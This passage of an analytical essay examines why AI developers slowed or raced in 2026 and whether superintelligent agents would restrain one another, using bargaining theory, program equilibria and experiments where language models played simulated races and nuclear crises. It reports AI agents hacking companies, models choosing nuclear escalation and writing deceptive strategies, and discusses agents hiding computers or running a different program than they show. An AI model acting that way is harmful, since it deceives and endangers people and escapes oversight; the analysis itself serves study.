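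Evidence doesn't fully explain the slowdowns, however. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026, before the July disclosures, and Amodei said it probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Google had its own evidence after Gemini hacked into three companies in May during a test of its cybersecurity abilities, but it isn't known to have paused any training. Perhaps Google's leaders found this less alarming than what happened at OpenAI, because in two of the three cases Gemini had simply found passwords and credentials in a public repository.

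OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work without waiting for a promise from anyone, so distrust does not prevent every company from slowing down first. Distrust is a better explanation of why they stopped so little. A company may be willing to pause alone for six weeks but not six months, because each extra week gives it more to lose if its rivals keep going.

Its other prediction, that restraint grows with verification, has hardly been tested. METR's stay at Anthropic was a start, but METR was measuring how fast the company was improving its models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Rivals who read the report learned that Anthropic had sped up, which wouldn't encourage them to slow down. OpenAI had only begun to allow what Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, called "at least some form of embedded evaluators".

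The stakes explain what the companies held back. They mostly delayed work that would have benefited them later and kept selling the products that were already earning money. GPT-6.1 Astra is the main exception, though OpenAI had another flagship on sale. The stakes may also explain who slowed down. OpenAI and Anthropic were ahead, by Alberto's estimate, and could lose a few weeks without falling behind, while Google could use those weeks to catch up.

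Fudenberg and Koh's September model is consistent with all of this, since in it a great enough danger makes the leader slow down while the firm behind races to catch up. If the incidents convinced OpenAI and Anthropic that the danger was greater than they had thought, they would slow down and Google wouldn't. On this reading, new evidence probably caused the slowdowns, and cost and distrust probably kept them short. But an account that uses all three explanations is hard to refute, and there are too few events to show how much each contributed.

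### Why the test is a rough one

Almost everything we know about the pauses comes from the companies. No outsider had a copy of Anthropic's original training schedule, and Tech Trenches points out that no outsider will see when pretraining starts either. The prospectus is better evidence than the essay, because a company that lies in a prospectus can get into legal trouble. Even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something, but nobody outside OpenAI has measured its "real competitive cost".

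Developers can also fall behind schedule for ordinary reasons, such as late chips or a failed experiment, and later describe the delay as caution. They choose what to disclose. Google reported Gemini's break-ins in September, four months after they happened, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Google may have paused some work without telling anyone, so the lack of an announcement isn't strong evidence that it carried on as before.

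A bigger problem is that many things changed at once. Between July and November, AI agents attacked real organisations, a company prepared the largest stock-market listing on record, and voters elected a Congress more likely to regulate AI. Axios also reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. If executives slowed down because they were afraid of losing these people, racing had become less attractive to them, and their beliefs about the danger needn't have changed.

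To separate the explanations, we would need one of these things to change while the others stayed the same. Suppose evaluators inside every frontier company recorded the planned date of each large training run in advance and reported whether the company kept to it. If the companies then agreed to longer delays without a new incident or law, lack of trust had probably been holding them back. If they refused longer delays even though they could see their rivals keeping to the schedule, their stakes or beliefs would be the more likely explanation.

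A quiet period would help tell those two explanations apart. If several months passed without an alarming incident and the companies went back to full speed, though slowing down was no more expensive than before, that would mean their restraint had depended on how frightened they were. If they raced again as soon as they started losing paying customers because of a delay, while the evidence of danger was as bad as ever, their stakes would be the better explanation.

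This is why Anthropic's January deadline could be informative. Google may have a better model on sale by then, which would make a longer delay more costly. If embedded evaluators confirmed that Anthropic's security work was unfinished and the company extended the delay anyway, it would be hard to argue that it slows down only when delay costs it little. If it started training on time with the work unfinished, we would want to know whether it was more worried about losing customers or about a rival it couldn't trust to wait.

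## Whether superintelligent agents would restrain themselves where companies have not

Superintelligent agents don't exist yet, so nobody can watch them face a deadline like Anthropic's. Claims about how they might treat one another rest on theory and on cases such as the AI companies.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept racing after signing the 2023 statement on extinction, so agreeing that AI could cause a catastrophe does not always stop rivals from racing. Their behavior is weaker evidence against the claim that rivals would stop if they agreed on every probability, because the developers may never have agreed that closely. But in Fudenberg and Koh's September model, two firms know the hazard exactly and still race if it is low enough, so in theory even exact agreement does not always stop a race.

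The AI race alone can't show how often agents who agree about a danger hold back. Suppose 1,000 people could each have founded a frontier developer, all of them put the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent, and 990 decided against founding one. We would see ten companies, all racing. If only 12 such people could have founded one and two decided against it, we would see the same ten companies. In the first case 99 per cent held back and in the second 17 per cent did, but a survey of frontier developers would find no restraint in either.

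The companies aren't independent cases either, since some share founders and each has raced partly because the others did. So four leaders making the same choice may be little more evidence than one leader making it.

The same selection could happen among superintelligent agents. If 99 out of 100 would hold back, the one that wouldn't might gain power fastest and soon matter more than all the rest. The companies that race are also the most likely to build the first such agents, and they may train them to compete. So the companies' conduct could be a poor guide to how a typical superintelligent agent would behave, but a better guide to how the most powerful ones would.

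### Why intelligence might not bring restraint

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. An agent could be enormously skilled at this and want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

The orthogonality thesis fits Hume's view that beliefs can't move an agent to act without a desire, but it doesn't depend on that view. Even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, a very intelligent agent might never acquire them, or might have stronger desires that override them. But the thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It means we can't count on intelligence alone to produce restraint, but it doesn't show that superintelligent agents would race. Developers will try to build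 agents that care about people, and if they succeed, those agents might be more careful than the developers were.

A catastrophe for people also might not be one for superintelligent agents. A machine doesn't need food or clean air, and a pandemic wouldn't make it ill. If an agent would lose nothing in the catastrophe (L = 0), the break-even risk, G/(G + L), is 1, so the agent should accept any risk. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model hold back because a disaster would end their own profits, and two agents whose race endangered only people wouldn't have that reason.

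At first, the agents would probably need people to run power stations and chip factories, so L would be above zero. L would fall as machines took over that work.

Superintelligent agents might also face dangers of their own. A war between them could destroy the data centres they run on, and they could lose control of the more capable agents they built to succeed them. Bostrom argues that almost any agent has a reason to protect its final goals from change, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. An agent that couldn't be sure its successor would share its goals would have much the same problem as human developers have now. Two rival agents might then be in the same position as the companies, agreeing that a race to build successors was dangerous.

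Agents with different goals could still compete for the same things. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, notes that power, autonomy and resources help with almost any goal. For example, counting sand doesn't conflict with proving theorems, but an agent doing either could make use of every computer on Earth.

### How rivals who agree on every number can fight

Agents that want the same computers won't necessarily fight over them. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight when fighting destroys some of what they are fighting over. His argument also applies to other wasteful contests, including a dangerous race.

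Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100. Each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won, and A would have a 60 per cent chance of winning. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a fight, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than fighting. Fearon shows that such a range always exists if the prize can be divided and neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake.

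The range can disappear if the two sides disagree about the odds. If B thought it had a 70 per cent chance of winning, it would demand at least 60. A would still demand at least 50, and there is only 100 to share. Two agents with the same beliefs would not have this problem.

But rivals often have good reason to hide what they know. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, many Russians had a low opinion of Japan's army. According to Fearon, the Japanese had no good way to correct them. Russia had no reason to believe a boast, and Japan would have hurt its chances by explaining how it planned to win. A superintelligent agent that had found a secret way to disable its rival would be in the same position. Aumann's theorem wouldn't help, because it applies only when the two sides' probabilities are common knowledge.

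Two agents may fight even if they agree on each side's chances and payoffs. One cause is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later have a reason to break it and can't bind itself now. Suppose A is improving faster than B, and both know that A's chance of winning will rise to 90 per cent before they divide the prize. A could then get 80 by fighting, so it wouldn't accept less, and B could expect at most 20. B can get 30 by fighting now, so it attacks.

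A would rather avoid a war now, because it expects to get only 50 from one. It would promise B 35 and keep 65. But once its chance of winning reached 90 per cent, A would gain by breaking the promise, and B knows this.

Fearon writes that such a war occurs "despite (and in fact partially because of)" the two sides' agreement about power. If B had not foreseen A's rise, it would have waited and ended up with 20 or less. B fights because its forecast is accurate, so greater intelligence could make this kind of war more likely.

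Dividing the prize over time may not solve the problem. In Fearon's model, the two sides have something to divide in every period, forever. Suppose they divide 10 each year and value each year's share at nine tenths of the previous year's, so the whole stream is worth 100. A could let B have everything in the first year. In the second year, B could hope for a share of the remaining stream worth at most 20 then, or 18 today. B's total would be 28, less than the 30 it could get by fighting at once.

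If A's chance rose only to 70 per cent, B could hope for as much as 46, and peace would be possible. Sudden jumps in power, which AI may produce, are therefore more dangerous than small steps. Goldstein expects AI capabilities to grow unevenly, especially if AI systems improve themselves. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to states, which might attack a rival about to build superintelligence.

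A large advantage to striking first causes a related problem. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can safely trust the other. Expecting to meet again doesn't help, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can restrain each other only because each survives long enough to respond.

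Suppose each side still loses 10 by fighting, but A wins 75 per cent of the time if it attacks first and 45 per cent if B does. A can get 65 by attacking first and B can get 45, so keeping the peace would take 110 when there is only 100 to divide. Fearon thought cases this extreme were rare. He argued that even in July 1914, when Europe's leaders greatly exaggerated the advantage of attacking first, they didn't think war was certain regardless of what they agreed. A first-strike advantage usually just leaves fewer bargains that would hold.

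### How they might bargain instead

One reason to expect restraint is that war is wasteful. A and B would lose 20 between them by fighting, so a deal could leave both better off, and superintelligent agents should be good at finding one. They could pay each other, take turns, or trade a concession in one dispute for a concession in another.

If the prize can't be divided, they could draw lots for it. Fearon notes that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. A lottery that A won 60 per cent of the time would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is better for both than a war. If B lost the draw, though, it would have nothing and could still get 30 by fighting. For this sort of reason, Powell (2006), another political scientist, argues that the problem with indivisible prizes is really one of commitment.

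The side that is getting stronger could also limit its own strength. If A capped its chance of winning at 75 per cent, it would later demand at least 65, leaving B with up to 35, which is more than B would get from attacking now. A would also gain, since a war now would leave it with only 50. Fearon writes that European states sometimes did something similar by letting their rivals make gains to match their own. An AI agent could hand over some of its computers, though it might struggle to prove that it had no others hidden.

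More radically, an agent could change what it wants. Bostrom suggests that an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others check that it had done so. A could then promise B 35 and keep its word even after its chance of winning had risen to 90 per cent. People find this hard to do. A chief executive who sincerely promises to pause may change his mind, or the board may replace him. If superintelligent agents could bind themselves like this, they could make deals that companies can't.

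### What agents could do by reading each other's code

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how readable code could produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects.

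Suppose cooperating means holding back, and the payoffs match the earlier prisoner's dilemma: 4 each if both hold back, 1 each if both race, and 5 for racing alone. If your rival has submitted Tennenholtz's program, you get 4 by submitting the same program. If you submit anything else, your rival's program races, and you get at most 1. Neither side gains by switching, so holding back is an equilibrium, even though neither cares about the other and they will never meet again.

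This works only if the two programs match exactly. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one of them could make the other defect. Two agents built by different companies would fail such a test.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied programs that try to prove what their opponent will do. One of these programs cooperates only if it can find a proof, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate. Two such programs cooperate with each other if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's.

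This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. The theorem says roughly that if a formal system can show that a proof of a statement would make it true, then the system can prove the statement. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it had a short enough proof, each program would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. Such a proof therefore exists, and the programs find it.

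A program that cooperates unless it finds proof that its opponent will defect seems more trusting, but by the same reasoning, two such programs defect against each other. Critch and colleagues conclude that even when each side can see exactly how the other works, the outcome of a single game can be counterintuitive and poorly understood. Superintelligent agents would presumably understand these games better than people do, but they would have to prove things about minds far more complicated than these short programs.

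Simulation, like proof, can relax the exact-match test. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, considers programs that run their opponent's program to see what it does. These are less brittle because they treat opponents that behave the same way alike, even if their code differs. Full access to a rival's code is still a strong assumption, as Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. But in their experiments with a prisoner's dilemma, even partial access helped, and more access sustained more cooperation.

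All these results assume that the program you read is the one that will act. In Tennenholtz's setting, a shared computer runs both programs, so neither player can submit one and run another. Two superintelligent agents might have no such computer. One could show its rival a peaceful program and run a different one, or run the peaceful one while a hidden copy prepared an attack.

To prevent this, each would need to know what was running on every large computer the other controlled. They might build new machines together while watching each other, but each would still have to show that it had no other machines. Inspectors face much the same problem with AI companies' data centres. Greater intelligence might improve inspections but also make hiding easier.

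An agent that reveals its code may also expose its weaknesses, as Japan would have done by revealing its war plans. Readable code doesn't rule out deception either. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs for games in which players can read each other's code, and some of the resulting strategies were deceptive.

### How they would decide who gets what

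Even agents that could read each other's code perfectly might fail to agree on a split. Tennenholtz proved that his method can sustain any possible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others did their worst to it. If the worst in the first example is war, every split between 50–50 and 70–30 can be an equilibrium. His programs cooperate only if they are identical, so if A's program proposed 68–32 and B's proposed 52–48, each would punish the other.

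An agent that can commit to keeping a promise can also commit to carrying out a threat. Suppose A can commit to fighting unless it gets 68, and B can commit to fighting unless it gets 48. If neither commits, they settle on 60–40.

| | B stays flexible | B insists on 48 |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | A gets 60, B gets 40 | A gets 52, B gets 48 |
| **A insists on 68** | A gets 68, B gets 32 | War: A gets 50, B gets 30 |

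Each side does best by insisting while the other stays flexible, but does better to give way if the other has already insisted. If they must choose without seeing the other's choice, in one equilibrium each insists 80 per cent of the time. Both then insist, and so go to war, 64 per cent of the time, although both understand the game perfectly. In two other equilibria, only one side insists and there is no war, but each side wants to be the one that insists.

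When commitments are visible, the agent that commits first has an advantage. An agent might therefore commit as early as possible, perhaps before it has studied its rival or even confirmed that the rival exists. If two agents both did this, they could discover too late that their demands were incompatible. Companies can make threats too, but their leaders can usually back down, and in this game backing down would prevent a war.

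The agents could avoid the problem if both recognised one split as the natural choice, but there are several candidates. They could divide the prize 50–50. Sharing equally the 20 they save by not fighting gives 60–40, and dividing the prize in proportion to what each would get from a war gives 62.5–37.5. A would prefer the last and B the first, and neither would be making a mistake.

Goldstein argues that AI systems and people might lack what game theorists call focal points, or natural meeting points, because they have so little in common. Wars between people sometimes stop at borders or spare cities, but an AI system might have neither. Superintelligent agents with similar designs would have more in common with one another than with us, so they might find it easier to reach a settlement among themselves.

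### Whether two agents could become one

A and B could also end their rivalry by merging into a single agent. They would build a successor that gave some weight to each of their goals and hand over everything they controlled to it, so neither would be left to break the agreement.

The standard proposal, from Harsanyi, is to maximise a weighted sum of the parties' utilities. If A's goal has a weight of w, the merged agent maximises w times A's utility plus (1 − w) times B's. This can go wrong even when both sides accept the weights. Suppose A and B both value every extra computer equally, and A's goal has a weight of 60 per cent. The merged agent would devote all its computers to A's goal, because each computer adds more to the weighted sum there. It would divide them 60–40 only if the goals had the right kind of diminishing returns, or if A and B wrote a sharing rule into their agreement.

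Shared beliefs do help here. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) shows that maximising a fixed weighted sum of two parties' utilities is not generally efficient when their beliefs differ. Suppose A is 90 per cent sure that an experiment will succeed, while B is 90 per cent sure it will fail. Both would prefer a merged agent that served A after a success and B after a failure to one that always gave their goals equal weight, since each would expect to get its way. If they agreed about the experiment, they wouldn't need this side bet, and the merger would be simpler.

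But A and B would still have to choose the weights, which is another argument about how to divide the prize. They would also have a reason to arm themselves before merging. Suppose they split equally what they save by not fighting, so that each percentage point A adds to its chance of winning brings it one more point of the prize. If A can raise its chance by 5 points using resources worth 3 points, it gains by doing so. If B does the same, the odds return to where they were, and the two might merge only after wasting 6 points' worth of resources on a race that neither needed.

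OpenAI's old promise to stop competing and help another careful project was a human version of agents merging instead of competing. The company never merged with a rival on those terms. Superintelligent agents could make a merger more binding, since a merged agent need not contain two opposing groups, as a merged company might. But neither agent could be sure that the other had put all of itself into the merger.

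### Whether they would come to want the same things

This bargaining would be unnecessary if rational agents eventually came to want the same things, as some followers of Kant believe. The Oxford University Press blog post suggests how that might happen. Every rational agent wants knowledge, because it helps with any other goal. Superintelligent agents trying to understand the universe might discover a God, a cosmic purpose or some other source of value, and abandon their earlier goals.

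Humeans would reply that learning of a cosmic purpose wouldn't make an agent care about it. Bostrom's more modest reply doesn't require Hume to be right. Even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, an agent might plan and predict brilliantly while lacking whatever ability it needs to understand those facts.

He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild discomfort next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational, but such a man could be extremely good at getting what he wanted. The blog post likewise accepts that a machine could be very powerful without being the kind of rational agent whose values might converge.

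An agent that foresaw a change in its values might also try to prevent the change. If its only goal was counting sand, and it expected philosophy to change that goal, then by its own standards it should avoid philosophy.

A better version of the Kantian argument doesn't require agents to have the same ends. Kant's basic moral principle is to act only on rules that we could want everyone to follow. A developer who raced while hoping that everyone else would hold back would break this principle. Two agents with entirely different goals could both accept it and hold back, much as two people with different religions can both refuse to steal. But the agents would have to care about the principle, and Hume would ask why intelligence should make them care.

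If superintelligent agents' values did converge, people might not benefit. The blog post warns that the agents could discover some higher purpose in which humans don't matter. They might live in perfect harmony with one another and set people aside to pursue it.

### How superintelligent agents would differ from companies

Fearon deliberately left out two common causes of war. Some leaders are biased, and some gain from a war while other people suffer the harm. Both may help explain the AI race. Superintelligent agents might be less prone to wishful thinking, which would remove one reason for racing. But if people would suffer most from the agents' conflicts, the agents would be like leaders who send others to fight. Sympathy, guilt and a horror of killing have probably prevented some human conflicts, and we can't assume that an artificial mind would have these scruples without our biases.

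Competition law may stop companies from agreeing to pause, and superintelligent agents that could ignore it would be freer to make such a deal. But the law also protects companies from each other. OpenAI can sue a rival that steals its secrets, and Anthropic doesn't have to worry that Google will destroy its data centres. Agents too powerful for any court to control would have less of this protection if cooperation failed.

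The number of rivals matters too. Two superintelligent agents would have fewer parties to satisfy than a dozen AI companies and several governments. A single dominant agent would have nobody to race against, but it might also have no reason to bargain with people. Goldstein limits his analysis to AI with roughly human power because, he writes, theories of strategic conflict don't apply to people stepping on anthills. In the first example, if A were certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting, it would have no reason to offer B anything. Superintelligent agents could therefore show restraint towards one another but not towards people.

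Superintelligent agents would presumably think and act much faster than companies. Two agents that noticed each other's moves within seconds could respond to a broken promise almost immediately, and Fudenberg and Koh's models suggest that quick responses usually help rivals hold back. But the agents' relative power could change within hours. The agent falling behind would then have very little time to decide whether to attack before the other became too strong, and people would have even less time to help them reach a deal.

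The biggest difference may be that software can copy itself exactly. Bostrom suggests that it might make more sense to tell such agents apart by their final goals than by their bodies or memories. A million copies that all aimed for the same state of the world would in effect be one actor. They could even use Tennenholtz's original program, because their code would be identical. Copies stored in many places would also be hard to destroy, so a rival would gain less by attacking first.

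But copying doesn't always produce allies. If an agent's goal is to personally survive or be in charge, each copy will want this for itself. Copies also share their mistakes, so a million of them could all underestimate a danger in the same way, and pooling their estimates wouldn't correct the error. Even if the copies never fought each other, they could still race against copies of a different agent.

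## How current AI models behave in simulated races

Researchers have put current large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, in charge of imaginary companies in a game and recorded whether they choose speed or safety. People played the same game first, so we can compare their choices with the models'.

### The race that people played

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up paid volunteers online and told each to run a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe development moved a company forward one step, and unsafe development moved it one and a half.

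Unsafe development also earns more points in every round: 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company in front at the end wins 100 points, or the two share them if they are level.

The winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which it played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game. If the companies tie, both face this risk, but a company that loses the race does not.

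The table shows what these rules imply for a nine-round race in which each company always makes the same choice.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10 per cent, a company earns more by racing, whatever its rival does, and two companies that race earn slightly more than two that play safe. At 60 and 90 per cent, the game looks like a trust dilemma, because a company earns more by racing only if its rival races too.

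Players can change their choice from round to round, which makes restraint harder. Against a rival that always plays safe, one unsafe round out of nine is enough to win the whole prize. Even in the most dangerous version, that round adds only a 10 per cent risk of a setback, and it raises the player's payoff from about 59 points to about 99.

Among 338 participants, the average share of unsafe choices after the first round was 64.0 per cent when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 55.8 per cent when it was 60, and 56.4 per cent when it was 90. People weren't more careful at 90 than at 60, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted they would be. Participants' willingness to gamble, measured beforehand in a separate task, didn't predict their choices.

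The rival's behaviour better predicted a player's choice. In the simpler analyses, the odds that a player would choose the unsafe option were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker, because being behind had a statistically significant effect in only one of the two fullest analyses, and the researchers hadn't planned to look for that effect.

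### What the models did

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play this game. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself, ten at each level of risk. The table shows the share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds, and then over the race at each level of risk. The figures for people at each level leave out the first round.

| Player | First five rounds | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
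|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | not given | not given | not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | nearly all | not given | almost none |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| People | 56% | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 100% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 100% | 80.1% | 69.9% |

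GPT-5-nano mostly played safe, even when racing earned more points. The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, but they still chose the unsafe option more than half the time when the risk was 90 per cent. At that level, two companies that always race can expect 6.8 points each, compared with 59 if both play safe.

Claude Opus 5 came closest to the best strategy, given the payoffs, for two companies that make the same choice. It raced when the risk was low and played safe when it was high, and its overall racing rate of 33 per cent suggests that it mostly played safe at the middle level too. It may not have reasoned from the payoffs, since a habit of becoming cautious when a large risk appears in the prompt would lead to the same choices. It also played against a copy of itself, so we can't tell how it would respond to a Gemini model that raced.

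People varied much more than any one model did. When a computer program sorted 760 records of human and AI play into groups with similar moves, it found eleven common patterns. People's records included all eleven, while Claude Opus 5's included only two. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people did next but was little help in predicting what GPT-5.4-nano did, even though the model's average was almost the same as the human average.

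Unsafe choices did not become steadily more common as the number of companies rose. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16.2 per cent of the time with three companies, 26.8 per cent with four and 21.9 per cent with five. For GPT-5.4-nano the figures were 83.7, 87.0 and 84.0 per cent. Pham and colleagues ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk and number of companies, and the payoffs changed with the number of companies, so small differences mean little.

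None of this tests whether a shared danger stops a race, because a setback ruins only the winning company, and the losers keep their earnings however reckless the winner was. The danger is more like bankruptcy than the catastrophe that AI developers say they fear. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) studies an earlier, theoretical version of the game, where again only the risk-takers bear the losses.

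### When everyone can lose

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) used a game that other researchers had devised to study climate change. Six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, there is a set chance that everyone loses everything.

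If every player pays an equal share of the target, each gives up 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody pays, each can expect to keep 36 units when the risk of disaster is 10 per cent, but only 4 when it is 90 per cent. Preventing the disaster is therefore worth an equal share only if the risk is above 50 per cent.

Five models each played in groups of six copies of itself. Four of them paid about an equal share at every risk above zero, whether or not the disaster was worth preventing. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero and the money was wasted. By contrast, groups of people in the original experiment reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90 per cent and in none when it was 10 per cent.

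Huynh and colleagues also asked the models, separately from the game, whether they would earn more by sharing the cost or by paying nothing and missing the target. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but kept paying the same amount in the game. A very risk-averse player might do this, but not one that wanted the highest average payoff. AI companies race despite believing AI is dangerous. These models did roughly the reverse, paying to prevent a disaster even when their own answers implied that preventing it wasn't worth the cost.

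One unreliable player could make a careful group miss its target, much as one company could ruin a pause in AI development. Qwen3-235B usually contributed its share for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

Huynh and colleagues then calculated which models would spread if players copied whoever earned more. In a population of six, copying favoured the models that contributed the least. When the risk was 90 per cent, the groups selected this way reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for groups picked at random. But in a population of 30, when the risk was 50 or 90 per cent, copying favoured Gemini, which contributed exactly its share. So competition may not always select the most reckless agents.

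### Changing what the models want

In one version of the common-pool game, Huynh and colleagues kept the rules the same and added a statement that nothing mattered to the player except its own final cash payoff. The table shows the average number of units each player paid.

| Model | No risk, no goal stated | No risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
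| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the selfish goal, three of the models wasted much less when there was no danger. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna still paid their full share when disaster was likely. This is compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's result that selfish firms can hold back to protect their own profits. But of the three, only GPT-5.6 Luna paid much less when the danger was small, so only it seems to have weighed the danger against the cost.

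This experiment comes close to testing whether motives matter when information stays the same. But Huynh and colleagues didn't try telling the models to care about the whole group, so the change may have come from having any clear goal at all. They also gave all six copies the same instruction, so agents with different goals never interacted.

Pham and colleagues changed the players' attitude to risk in the AI race by adding a description of the company's executive to the prompt. Moving from the most cautious of six descriptions to the most daring raised unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. The effect is large, but telling a model that its executive likes risk is close to telling it to play unsafe. They also wrote descriptions of executives who favour mutual restraint or all-out competition, which would be more relevant here, but they don't report results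 for them.

### Rivals in a nuclear crisis

The models were much less cooperative when they played the leaders of hostile states. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash through 21 simulated crises between two nuclear powers, totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intended action and secretly chose what they would actually do, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

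No model ever chose to accommodate its rival or withdraw, even when it was losing. At most, models reduced the level of violence. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. Conflicts got worse faster when each side found the other's threats credible, although Fearon's argument about commitment might lead us to hope that credible promises would keep the peace.

Deadlines changed who won. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three games with a deadline. Payne describes a model that seemed passive in open-ended crises but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it would otherwise lose at a deadline. This resembles the end of an AI race as Tan models it. But three games of each kind is a very small sample, and a model that loses a simulated war suffers no harm.

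Models gave less alarming answers when asked for advice in a crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In scenarios about escalation, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons between 8 and 23 per cent of the time. Each question stood alone, so no rival could provoke the models turn after turn, as in Payne's games.

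### How much the prompt matters

Many of these answers were unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, with the options in a random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Three of the models chose nuclear options more often when the researchers added to the prompt that the state's survival was in danger and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike.

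The same problem affects the AI race. In one set of trials with a Qwen model, Pham and colleagues kept the rules fixed but changed the story about what the players were doing, and unsafe play ranged from zero to about 33 per cent. They also tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22.2 per cent of the time, and expected payoffs 16.7 per cent. The models in the main comparison may do better, but we can't assume that a model that plays safe understands why it should.

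Models also learn from human writing, which presumably includes a lot about arms races, climate negotiations and the prisoner's dilemma. A model that contributes its share may be repeating what people think a decent player should do, and one that escalates may be imitating war stories. A superintelligent agent might work out its own strategy instead. It might also inspect its rival's code or bind itself to a promise, which none of these games allowed. Agents can already act outside a set list of options, as the ones that attacked Hugging Face in July did.

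### The experiment that is missing

No experiment seems to have given AI agents the same information about a shared danger, checked that they believed the same things, and then varied only their goals. The simulated AI race could do this with a few changes. For example, each unsafe round could add 5 percentage points to the chance that both companies lose everything, whichever company played it. The researchers would tell both agents this and ask each one separately how likely disaster would be if neither, one or both of them raced. They would analyse pairs that gave different answers separately from pairs that agreed.

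In some pairs, both agents would want the highest combined total for the two companies, whichever one won. In others, each agent would want only its own company to do well. In a third group, the two agents would have different kinds of goals, such as curing disease and making money. Half of the pairs in each group would also have an inspector who reported a company's choice to its rival in time for the rival to respond.

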